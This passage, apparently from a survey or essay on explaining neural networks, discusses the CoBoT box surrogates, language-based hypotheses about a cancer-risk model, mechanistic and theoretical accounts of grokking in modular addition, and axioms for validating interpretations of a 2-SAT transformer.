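CoBoT can use the boxes to answer more than one question. If someone asks why the network approved an applicant at (6, 4), it returns the ranges of the second box. If someone asks what a refused applicant would look like, it returns the nearest box with the other label, which here contains only (2, 4). This fits van Fraassen's view that an explanation answers a particular question in a particular context and a single theory can supply many such answers.

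### Results on three sets of data

Müller and colleagues tried CoBoT on three small networks, each with four hidden layers of 32 neurons. One network sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes using seven measurements. It classifies only 64 per cent of them correctly, but the boxes have to reproduce all its labels, including the wrong ones.

The abalone run that Müller and colleagues describe most fully used integrated gradients as the explainer and set k to 2. CoBoT processed 1,671 observations and updated its boxes 328 times, counting each new box for an uncovered input as an update. It finished with 72 boxes, 17 of which contained a single observation. The boxes gave the network's label for 87 per cent of 626 unseen abalone, gave a wrong label for about 2 per cent, and did not cover the remaining 11 per cent. One pair of features accounted for 144 of the 328 updates. These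 two features rise together, and one of the three classes lay among the others, where rectangles did not easily capture it.

The table gives a selection of the results, including runs on breast-cancer data and on measurements of dried beans.

| Data | Explainer | k | Observations | Updates | Feature sets | Boxes | Agreement on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | Integrated gradients | 2 | 1,671 | 328 | 18 | 72 | 87% |
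| Abalone | LIME | 4 | 1,671 | 145 | 12 | 13 | 98% |
| Breast cancer | Integrated gradients | 2 | 10,000 | 404 | 35 | 62 | 98% |
| Breast cancer | Integrated gradients | 6 | 10,000 | 2,325 | 304 | 440 | 87% |
| Dry beans | LIME | 2 | 5,445 | 528 | 52 | 71 | 97% |
| Dry beans | Integrated gradients | 6 | 5,445 | 2,080 | 567 | 588 | 74% |

The figures in the last column probably overstate how well the boxes predict. To choose which collection of boxes to use for an unseen input, Müller and colleagues first run the local explainer on that input. The explainer needs the network, and it scores the features for the label the network has already given. So the boxes' prediction depends on that label as well as the input, and the choice of features may already reveal the label.

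The abalone run with LIME suggests that this happens. It ended with 13 boxes for 12 feature sets, so at least 11 of the sets had only one box, with one label. For those sets, the features LIME selected were enough to determine the label of every observed input. The 98 per cent agreement may therefore be due more to LIME's selection, which depended on the classifier's output, than to the ranges in the boxes. Comparing the boxes with a rule that uses only the feature set would test this.

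### Perfect agreement with the past

CoBoT agrees with all past observations in every run, because the program keeps revising until it does. This is easy to achieve, since a separate box for each observation would also agree with all of them, even if the labels were random. Boxes cannot fit the data only when two inputs have the same values on the selected features but different labels. In that case, the group's later version of CoBoT raises k by one and starts again.

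Agreement with past observations does not guarantee agreement with new ones, as the dry-bean network shows. With integrated gradients and k = 6, CoBoT built 588 boxes, almost half of which contained a single observation. The boxes matched all 5,445 past observations but only 74 per cent of the unseen ones. Müller and colleagues suggest that larger values of k may need more data.

These boxes also do badly on brevity. The dry-bean network has about 3,900 parameters, while its 588 boxes, on six features each, can need about 7,600 numbers for their limits and labels. The 72 abalone boxes are much shorter than their network, at about 360 numbers to roughly 3,500. But in both cases, applying the boxes to a new input also requires the explainer, which requires the network, so the surrogate adds to the network rather than replacing it with something shorter.

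A single box meets Boge and Mosig's demand for testable explanations. It implies that every future input with the same important features and with values in the same ranges will get the same label, so one query can refute it. The method as a whole is much harder to refute, because CoBoT can accommodate almost any contradiction by adding boxes. Van Fraassen's idea of commitment allows for revision, but a scientist who commits to a theory is also betting that it can account for new phenomena without being given up. That bet carries little risk with CoBoT, because only the practice of drawing boxes has to survive.

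CoBoT also generalises from observed cases rather than deriving its boxes from anything known about the network. Its rule that everyone in a certain range gets a loan could therefore be true only by accident, as in Hempel's example of a school board whose members all happen to be bald. The network is a known function, so one could try to prove from its weights that the label stays the same throughout a box, but CoBoT does not attempt this.

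### What the local explainer gets wrong

Müller and colleagues include the explainer to improve internal fidelity. Without it, CoBoT could draw its boxes on any features that happened to separate the labels. But the boxes can be only as faithful as the explainer, and attribution scores often don't show how a network responds to a feature.

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) describe several such faults. In some studies LIME and SHAP rarely agreed about the same output, and usually neither could be checked because nobody knows the correct explanation. In another study, saliency maps for trained networks looked strikingly similar to maps for untrained networks with random weights. They propose that researchers first require a method to give similar explanations for similar inputs and different ones for clearly different inputs, then check whether several methods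 that meet this requirement agree. They accept that agreement would not prove an explanation correct, because all the methods could be wrong in the same way.

CoBoT's results depend heavily on the choice of explainer. For the same abalone network with k = 4, integrated gradients led to 62 feature sets and 99 boxes, while LIME led to 12 feature sets and 13 boxes. Both versions agree with all past observations, but they differ greatly in which features they identify as important.

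An unreliable explainer can also hide contradictions. Suppose two applicants are nearly identical, and the network approves one and refuses the other. If the explainer selects income and debt for the first but income and age for the second, CoBoT puts them in separate collections and never compares them. Müller and colleagues regard overlaps between collections as harmless because, according to the explainer, the network used different features in each. That is reasonable only if the explainer identified those features correctly.

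Sometimes the explainer gives CoBoT no supporting features. On the breast-cancer data, LIME assigned no positive score to any feature for 56 per cent of the observations, and agreement on unseen inputs fell below 50 per cent. Müller and colleagues call an output with no supporting features conceptually meaningless, and note that the user can switch to integrated gradients. The later version of CoBoT rejects observations whose scores are all negative, so "agreement with every observation" covers only the observations that the explainer could handle.

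### Whether the hidden workings matter

Müller and colleagues treat the network's true reasoning as unobservable by definition and do not claim to have found it. They use the explainer only to rule out some of the surrogates that would otherwise fit. The group has since stated that attribution scores cannot show whether a surrogate's reasoning matches the network's. A constructive empiricist would not consider this a defect, because a theory can be acceptable without being true of what cannot be observed.

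This reply answers the complaint that the boxes may not match the network's internals, but it depends on those internals being unobservable. Van Fraassen is cautious about electrons because nobody can see one without instruments. Anyone who has a network's weights can print every activation, and a printed activation is as easy to observe as a printed label. Integrated gradients uses gradients, which a program normally calculates from the weights, so in those runs the network was not really a black box.

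The reply is more convincing for an outside auditor who can query a bank's network but cannot see its weights. The auditor would gain a record of the network's decisions, a set of rules that fit them and a history of every revision. These would be useful even if the rules were poor predictors. But the auditor would have to use an explainer that works from queries alone, such as LIME.

### Explanations as hypotheses in plain language

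Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, propose a much shorter kind of theory. They define an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what a model does, one that can be used to predict the model's outputs on a stated range of inputs. On this view, a saliency map is only a measurement, much like the first microscope images of mitochondria, from which nineteenth-century viewers could learn nothing about energy production. A good explanation must be open to criticism, independent of the authority of the person who proposed it, and hard to vary, so that replacing one of its terms with another, such as "meadow" with "airplane", would ruin its predictions.

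Schirris and colleagues use the example of a network that estimates risk for patients with colorectal cancer from stained tissue slides. It divides a slide into small square patches and combines information from them into one score. From earlier analyses of the network, they hypothesised that it gives higher scores to patches with disorganised or fast-growing tumour, tumour invading fat, or an aggressive border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue. They expected it to give lower scores to patches with better-organised tissue and immune cells.

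They tested parts of this by moving the patch gradually across a slide, so that a new feature came into view while most of the patch stayed the same. The score rose when healthy glands entered the patch, although the hypothesis implied that it would fall. It also rose when immune cells entered, again contrary to the hypothesis, though patches with immune cells had low scores in many other places. The score rose as predicted when fat cells mixed with tumour entered, and this result was highly consistent across slides. So two of the three claims failed in at least some places. Other things also change as a patch moves, so these tests are less controlled than changing one number in a table.

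To score a whole hypothesis, Schirris and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, describe each patch and then use the description and the hypothesis to predict whether the network's score would be high or low. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-scoring patch ranks above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. They used 132 hand-picked patches from 15 slides and repeated the test on the 29 patches with the most extreme scores.

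| Hypothesis given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 29 extreme patches |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Tumour lowers the score, immune cells raise it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour raises the score, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed hypothesis | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The cow and camel hypothesis did little better than guessing, as expected of a control. Reversing the tumour hypothesis pushed its score well below chance, so GPT-4o was evidently following its instructions. But the detailed hypothesis did no better than a version of two short sentences, and the scoring did not identify the claims that had failed in the sliding tests. The scores are also imprecise. On the extreme patches the margins of error are around 0.1, and inverting the predictions from the reversed hypothesis would give a score of 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for the same claim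 stated directly.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because the hypothesis may be wrong or GPT-4o may have misread the tissue. Schirris and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce such misreadings. More capable models are now available, but a model would still have to judge whether a patch contains "disorganised tumour". The prediction depends on that judgement as well as the hypothesis, so it is not deduced from stated assumptions alone.

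These predictions are better than CoBoT's in one respect. GPT-4o receives only the patch and the hypothesis, so the network's output cannot influence the prediction. The hypothesis is also only a few sentences long, although the network is much larger than any that Müller and colleagues studied. But the hypothesis predicts the scores only roughly and does not explain why healthy glands raise them. To find out, Schirris and colleagues would have to examine what the network computes from the glands.

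## Modular addition: a network explained first and derived later

Researchers have studied the internal computations of one small network in much more detail. The network does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. In general, the answer c is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out from a trained network's weights how it computes c. Other researchers have since tried to show why training produces that method.

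### The network and its delayed success

The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, and its attention heads carry information from one symbol to another. The input was "a b =" and the output was a score, or logit, for every possible answer. Nanda and colleagues set p to 113 and gave the network one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. They encoded each number as a one-hot code, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0 elsewhere, so the code did not indicate that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

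Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data. It then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

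### Addition by rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds by turning around a circle:

1. It converts a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. These values place each number at an angle on a circle. The whole number k is the frequency, and the network uses a few different values of k.
2. It combines the angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder.
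3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up these cosines over its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Take p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. The sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2.

| Possible answer c | a + b − c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.809 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
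| 3 | 4 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.809 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but with p = 113 some wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines separates it clearly from the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

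### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves. They then approximated the logits for every pair and every possible answer, about 1.4 million numbers, with a sum of five cosines, which accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. The theory uses ten fitted quantities, the frequency and size of each cosine, to describe the output of a network with more than 220,000 parameters. Replacing the real logits with the approximation lowered the loss on unseen pairs by about 80 per cent.

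Nanda and colleagues also examined the neurons, because a formula could match the network's outputs without matching its internals. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple function of waves at a single frequency, while the other 79 fit this description less well. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 433 with these functions, the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

The most direct evidence comes from ablation, removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. If the network had used some other method and produced the waves only as a by-product, the first ablation should have done little harm and the second a great deal.

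Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Results were broadly similar for other prime moduli and for networks with more layers. The method carries over across networks, but someone has to read the frequencies off each one after training. These checks are approximations and experiments, and later work turns interpretations like this one into formal claims.

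### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, so they could look for it earlier in training, and they defined two measures to do this. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, and it falls as the Fourier method (named after the mathematics of splitting a signal into waves) begins to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

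During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the frequencies. Between then and about pass 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while the ordinary losses hardly changed. The network was building the Fourier method, but its answers to unseen pairs were still poor. Accuracy on those pairs jumped in the final phase, which lasted until about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. Weight decay favours the Fourier method because that method can do the same job with smaller weights.

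These measures depend on knowledge of the finished network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest effect, which would at least not require knowing the key frequencies in advance. They could not predict when the jump would come. All five networks finished memorising at around pass 1,400, but the later phases ended at different times.

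One account of grokking has been more successful at prediction. In 2023, Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, which need different amounts of weight to produce equally confident answers. According to the survey, this account predicted two further effects that experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised loses its accuracy on unseen cases, and in semi-grokking, that accuracy rises late but only partway.

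### A formula for the weights

The Fourier method explains how the transformer adds, but not why training led to it. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, simplified the question by studying a network with no attention and one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds its inputs and squares the result. Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task:

- the weight from input a to a neuron is cos(2πka/p + φ₁)
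- the weight from input b is cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)
- the weight from the neuron to answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ₃).

The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves sideways. Squaring cos A + cos B gives a term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Squaring thus supplies the multiplication that the Fourier method needs, but it also produces some unwanted waves. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every neuron, the useful waves, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), line up across neurons and reinforce one another. The unwanted waves have random phases and largely cancel, more completely when the network has more neurons.

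Gromov found that gradient descent produces nearly the same weights. In trained networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clusters around zero, and the remaining phases cancel the unwanted waves better than random phases do. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of more than two numbers, and trained networks again have similar weights. But such a formula only shows that a solution exists, and its connection to training was found by experiment rather than deduced.

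Gromov's networks also grokked without weight decay or any other explicit pressure towards small weights, while the transformers of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without such pressure. Weight decay may explain the late jump in the transformers, but it can't be necessary for grokking in general.

### Why training might favour waves

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a derivation from training. A network's margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer, measured on the input pair where this gap is smallest. Multiplying all the weights by ten widens the gap without improving the method, so margins are compared between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues shows that when training penalizes large weights, the margin of the best network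 approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks toward zero.

Morwani and colleagues then worked out which weights achieve the largest margin. They assumed Gromov's type of network, with squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, and a training set that contains every pair. They measured the size of the weights by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector and adding the cubes. Under these assumptions, each neuron's weights in a network with the largest margin are cosines of a single frequency, with phases that satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

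In the proof, a neuron's contribution to the margin, averaged over all pairs, is a sum over frequencies. Each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in the neuron's three sets of weights, and the limit on size applies to the squares of these strengths. If a neuron is split equally between two frequencies instead of using one, each strength falls to 1/√2 of its former value. Each product then falls to about 0.35, for a total of about 0.71, compared with 1 for a single frequency. Morwani and colleagues then combine single-frequency neurons so that every pair has the same margin, which requires all the frequencies.

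Unlike Gromov's formula, this explains why the weights should form waves of a single frequency. Other weights can also fit every pair, but with a smaller margin. The theorem describes the best possible network but does not prove that gradient descent will find it. In experiments with p = 71, trained networks came close to the predicted margin, and nearly every neuron used a single frequency. When Morwani and colleagues replaced squaring with ReLU, the more common activation, and used the ordinary measure of weight size, the strongest frequency typically accounted for only about 90 per cent of a neuron's input wave.

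The result agrees less well with the original transformer, which used five of its 56 possible frequencies instead of all of them. A shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain the difference, because the transformer had 512 and the theorem requires 448 at p = 113. The transformer had attention heads and ReLU, and it was trained on less than a third of the pairs with substantial weight decay. The theorem covers none of these conditions, so it explains the waves in the transformer only by analogy.

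More recent work shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training a single neuron on the task need not produce a wave of one frequency. This does not contradict Morwani and colleagues, whose theorem requires many neurons. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that in hand-built networks, square waves as input weights give higher accuracy than cosines with ReLU, but lower accuracy with squaring. So the exact wave shape derived by Gromov and by Morwani and colleagues may be partly due to their choice of activation.

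### Which frequencies come first

A theory has to follow training to predict the frequencies of a particular network. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks of Gromov's type whose weights all start very close to zero. It also allows codes other than one-hot for the numbers. The code for *a* is a fixed list *x* of *p* values, shifted round by *a* places, and a one-hot code is the special case in which *x* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any such list is a sum of waves, and |*x̂*[*k*]| is the strength of frequency *k* in *x*.

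Kunin and colleagues call a neuron dormant while its weights are so small that it has almost no effect on the output. Gradient descent first turns a dormant neuron's weights towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error, and the better the match, the faster the weights then grow. For a neuron tuned to frequency k, the strength of the best match is proportional to |x̂[k]|³, so neurons tuned to the strongest frequency become active first. They quickly remove that frequency from the error, and the loss drops. The neurons that are still dormant then align with the remaining error until those tuned to the next strongest frequency become active.

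The theory predicts the order in which a network learns its frequencies and the loss between drops. Kunin and colleagues tested it with p = 20 and a list x made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. By their formula, the loss after each step is the sum of the squared strengths still to be learned, divided by p. The loss should therefore start at 6.56, fall to 1.56, then to 0.31, and end at zero. A network with 18 hidden neurons learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and a simulation of the theory closely matched the course of training.

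The derivation has gaps. Kunin and colleagues have proved that their two-stage description converges to true gradient descent, but only for a much simpler kind of network. They also assume that all the neurons for one frequency become active together, and state that a dormant neuron's only best match, even locally, is at the strongest frequency. Read literally, this last claim seems wrong. If a neuron in their example is tuned to the wave of strength 5, moving 1 per cent of its squared weight to the wave of strength 10 would lower its match from 1 to about 0.993, so gradient descent would leave it where it is. The predicted order can still hold if some neurons start near the strongest frequency, because those still grow fastest, but a neuron's starting weights would then help to decide its frequency.

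The starting weights matter most for the one-hot code, which Nanda and colleagues used. A one-hot list contains every frequency in equal strength, so the rule about the strongest frequency cannot rank them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks and attributes the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights. Nobody has derived why the original transformer learned frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, or why it learned five.

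*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from adding two numbers to combining a sequence of k operations from any finite group. A group is a set of reversible operations, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. For groups in which order matters, matrices replace single waves. Marchetti and colleagues predict that a network learns these components one at a time, in an order that depends on their strength in the code and on the size of the matrices. With a one-hot code, smaller matrices should come first, and this preference should strengthen with sequence length. They report that the preference is subtle for pairs and pronounced for longer sequences, which would explain why it was hard to detect in earlier experiments on pairs.

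Marchetti and colleagues also calculate how many hidden neurons are enough to learn addition perfectly. For p = 113, their formula gives 336 neurons for adding two numbers, 896 for three and 5,376 for five. In 2,205 training runs, the number of neurons that networks needed grew roughly as predicted. Networks with more layers could use far fewer neurons by combining the numbers in stages. The researchers construct suitable weights for these deeper networks but do not prove that training finds them.

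| Account | Network | Main assumptions | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | One hidden layer, squared activation | Weights of the stated form, many neurons | All, by construction |
| Morwani and colleagues | One hidden layer, squared activation, at least 4(p − 1) neurons | Every pair in the training set, largest possible margin | All, but not how many neurons use each |
| Kunin and colleagues | One hidden layer, squared activation, at least 3p neurons | Every pair, weights that start near zero, neurons that activate in groups | Order of learning, if strengths in the code differ |
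| Marchetti and colleagues | One hidden layer, polynomial activation | Every sequence, weights that start near zero, neurons that keep their component once active | Order of learning for any finite group, barring ties |

### The clock and the pizza

All these accounts concern waves, but networks can use waves in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method that Nanda and colleagues found the "clock" and describes another, the "pizza". With the same training data, small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can determine which method it learns, and some networks use several methods side by side.

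A pizza network also places a and b on a circle. Instead of adding their angles, it takes the point halfway between them. The direction of this midpoint from the centre is half the combined angle, or exactly opposite to it, and either is enough to work out a + b. But if a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. The score for answer c is roughly

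|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

With p = 5 and k = 1, the pairs (3, 4) and (0, 2) both have the answer 2. The clock gives this answer a score of 1 for both pairs, while the pizza gives it 0.809 for (3, 4) and 0.309 for (0, 2). Both methods answer correctly, but a researcher can tell them apart by checking whether the scores depend on a − b. An explanation that holds for one network may therefore be wrong about another with the same design, data and accuracy.

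McCracken and colleagues have since argued that these methods are versions of one abstract procedure, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each frequency in a network narrows down the possible answers in a similar but approximate way, and together the frequencies leave only one. At k = 14, the right answer is hard to tell from answers 8 away, but k = 35 rules those out.

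Clock and pizza networks can share a description at this level because it covers how the frequencies work together, while the two formulas cover what happens within each frequency. The distinction between clock and pizza is needed to predict how confident a network will be about (0, 2), but not to predict its answers. Some networks may fit neither category. Gromov's network adds its waves before squaring them, much as a pizza network adds positions, but its unwanted terms cancel and its scores hardly depend on a − b.

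### Knowing the answer first

The researchers who derived the waves already knew about them. Gromov's paper appeared in the same month as Nanda and colleagues' paper, but it cites an earlier blog post that reported reverse-engineering a transformer trained on this task. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain the published finding. Knowing about the waves probably helped these researchers choose a setting where a proof was possible. Squaring produces exactly the products that the Fourier method needs, and Morwani and colleagues preferred their unusual measure of weight size because it let them combine neurons in the proof.

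A derivation can still be good when it comes late, and the margin theorem is precise enough to rule out other weights that would have solved the task equally well. Later theories also made predictions that went beyond what anyone had observed in the transformer. For example, one can choose a code, calculate the order in which a network should learn its frequencies, and train the network to check. That prediction could easily have failed. Simon compares mechanistic interpretability to biology and the theory of training to physics, and expects each to help the other. In this case, researchers found the structure through interpretability and then derived it from theory for simpler networks.

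The same sequence may not work for other tasks, because modular addition is unusually convenient. Its full definition fits on one line, and it treats every pair of numbers alike. Morwani and colleagues use this symmetry to give all pairs equal weight in their proof, and the Fourier transform then splits the problem into frequencies that they can solve separately. Photographs of cows have no exact symmetry of this kind, and nobody can write down the correct label as a function of the pixels.

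Even within arithmetic, most tasks are harder for a network to learn than modular addition. Any rule that turns two numbers into a third can be written as a table with p rows and p columns. For p = 5 there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ such tables, and most are so irregular that no network could fill in the missing entries. Networks can also fail on simple formulas. Gromov cites a³ + ab² + b, which neither transformers nor simpler networks learned to generalise even with more than 90 per cent of the table. Gromov also knew of no way to predict which formulas a given network would learn. Simon expects a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. If so, success with modular addition may reveal little about the theory that larger networks would need.

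## Small transformers: axioms for interpretations and proofs of accuracy

Nanda and colleagues supported their account of modular addition with approximations and ablations they chose themselves. Researchers studying other networks use other checks, which makes it hard to compare interpretations or to know when one is good enough. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a common standard, a set of axioms that relate an interpretation to a network's fixed weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use interpretations to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. Both groups take the weights as given and don't try to explain why training produced them.

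### Abstract interpretation

The axioms adapt abstract interpretation, a method from computer science that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing a program without running it on every input. The analyst replaces exact values with coarser descriptions, such as replacing a number with its sign. A negative number times a positive one is always negative, so a program that multiplies a positive input by −3 must return a negative number. An abstraction function, α, maps a number to its sign, and a concretisation function, γ, maps a sign back to numbers that have it.

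Palumbo and colleagues take the exact values to be a network's activations and the coarser descriptions to be human-readable symbols. The interpretation is a program that works on these symbols. The analyst divides the network and the interpretation into the same number of steps. After step i, αᵢ maps the network's activations to symbols, and γᵢ maps symbols back to activations.

Let Tᵢ(x) be the network's activations after its first i steps on input x, and let Rᵢ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the output t(x). Let hᵢ be step i of the interpretation, and Hᵢ(x) the symbols that the interpretation reaches after its own first i steps. The four axioms are:

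- Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x). If both programs run from the start, the symbols read off the network match those in the interpretation.
- Component equivalence: αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))). The symbols still match when step i of the interpretation starts from symbols read off the network, so mistakes in earlier steps do not count.
- Prefix replaceability: Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) = t(x). Replacing the network's first i steps with the interpretation's leaves the output the same.
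- Component replaceability: Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) = t(x). Replacing step i alone leaves the output the same.

Each equation must hold at every step with probability at least 1 − ε for a randomly drawn input. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting mismatches on test inputs. An attribution method satisfies its axioms on every network, but an interpretation can fail these axioms, so saying that it satisfies them is a claim about the particular network.

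The prefix axioms are necessary because errors accumulate. If each step is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, component equivalence guarantees only that the first i steps together are wrong on at most i per cent, which is no guarantee at all after 100 steps.

Palumbo and colleagues also sketch two informal axioms, which they leave for future work. Both assume that a compiler can turn the interpretation back into a network. The weaker axiom requires the compiled network to have the same architecture as the original, and the stronger one requires it to have the same weights as well. An interpretation that met the stronger axiom would let someone deduce the weights from the algorithm, which none of the four measurable axioms requires.

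### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins two conditions with "or". The task is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. For example, (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is satisfiable because both clauses are true when x₀ is true and x₁ and x₂ are false. The four clauses (x₀ or x₁), (x₀ or not x₁), (not x₀ or x₁) and (not x₀ or not x₁) cannot all be true, because each rules out one of the four possible pairs of values for x₀ and x₁.

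The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. After training on 1.2 million of them, the two-layer transformer gave the right answer for 99.76 per cent of the rest. According to Palumbo and colleagues, it works like this:

1. The first layer brings together the two halves of each clause and stores the clause at the position of its second half.
2. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 hidden neurons test the formula against particular choices of true and false. With five variables there are 32 choices, and each neuron responds to formulas that one choice, or a few, would satisfy.
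3. If any of these neurons responds strongly enough, the network outputs "satisfiable".

The network therefore checks the whole truth table. Faster methods exist for 2-SAT with many variables, but the table's 32 rows fit easily into a layer of this size.

The axioms helped organise the analysis, but the researchers had to find the algorithm by other means. The first layer's attention pattern, which records how strongly each position draws on the others, suggested that the layer was collecting clauses. Attention in the second layer was less informative, so they trained small decision trees to predict when each neuron would be active. They compared the trees with a simpler interpretation in which a neuron responds to any choice on a short list. The trees also allow exceptions. For example, one neuron responds if a certain choice satisfies the formula, unless either of two other choices also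 does.

With the decision trees, the estimates of ε were:

| Axiom | Collecting clauses | Testing choices | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

Each figure is the upper end of a confidence interval, so 0.004 per cent corresponds to no mismatches found in 80,000 formulas. The 18.2 per cent is less bad than it looks, because a formula counts as a mismatch if the trees are wrong about even one of the 34 neurons.

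The simpler interpretation was wrong about at least one neuron for 30.9 per cent of formulas, but its final answers differed from the network's on only 0.3 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the trees. Its lists cover all 32 choices without exceptions, so it always gives the logically correct answer and disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. Any correct method for 2-SAT would match the outputs equally well, including methods that try none of the choices. The evidence that this network enumerates choices comes from its neurons, which the simpler interpretation describes clearly less accurately than the trees do.

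Some of the agreement also depends on numbers that the researchers set by hand or measured. They counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but they wrote "active" back into the network as 2. Without this amplification, replacing the first two steps changed the answer for about 25 per cent of formulas when they used the trees, and 13 per cent when they used the simpler lists. The network adds up its neurons' contributions, so several moderate activations can together produce the answer "satisfiable". The interpretation treats this sum as a plain "or", and the amplification makes up for the difference.

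To show what the component axioms miss, Palumbo and colleagues damaged the interpretation by replacing each clause with a random one 1 per cent of the time. Each formula has ten clauses, so this affects nearly 10 per cent of formulas. The component scores for the two later steps did not change, because those tests start from the real network's activations, but the prefix equivalence score for the final answer rose from 1.3 to about 3 per cent.

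### Checking modular addition again

Palumbo and colleagues also re-examined the transformer that Nanda and colleagues explained. The original study contained evidence similar to what the two component axioms require, but nothing equivalent for the prefix axioms. Palumbo and colleagues learned α and γ from data as linear maps, and the interpretation passed all four axioms with no mismatches on the test pairs.

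This result is weaker than it sounds for the middle step, in which the network combines the two angles. The axioms compare symbols, which either match or do not, but cosines are continuous numbers. Palumbo and colleagues therefore counted two sets of values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the mismatch rate was 100 per cent. The interpretation gives the network's answer every time, but the angles inside the network differ noticeably from the ideal ones.

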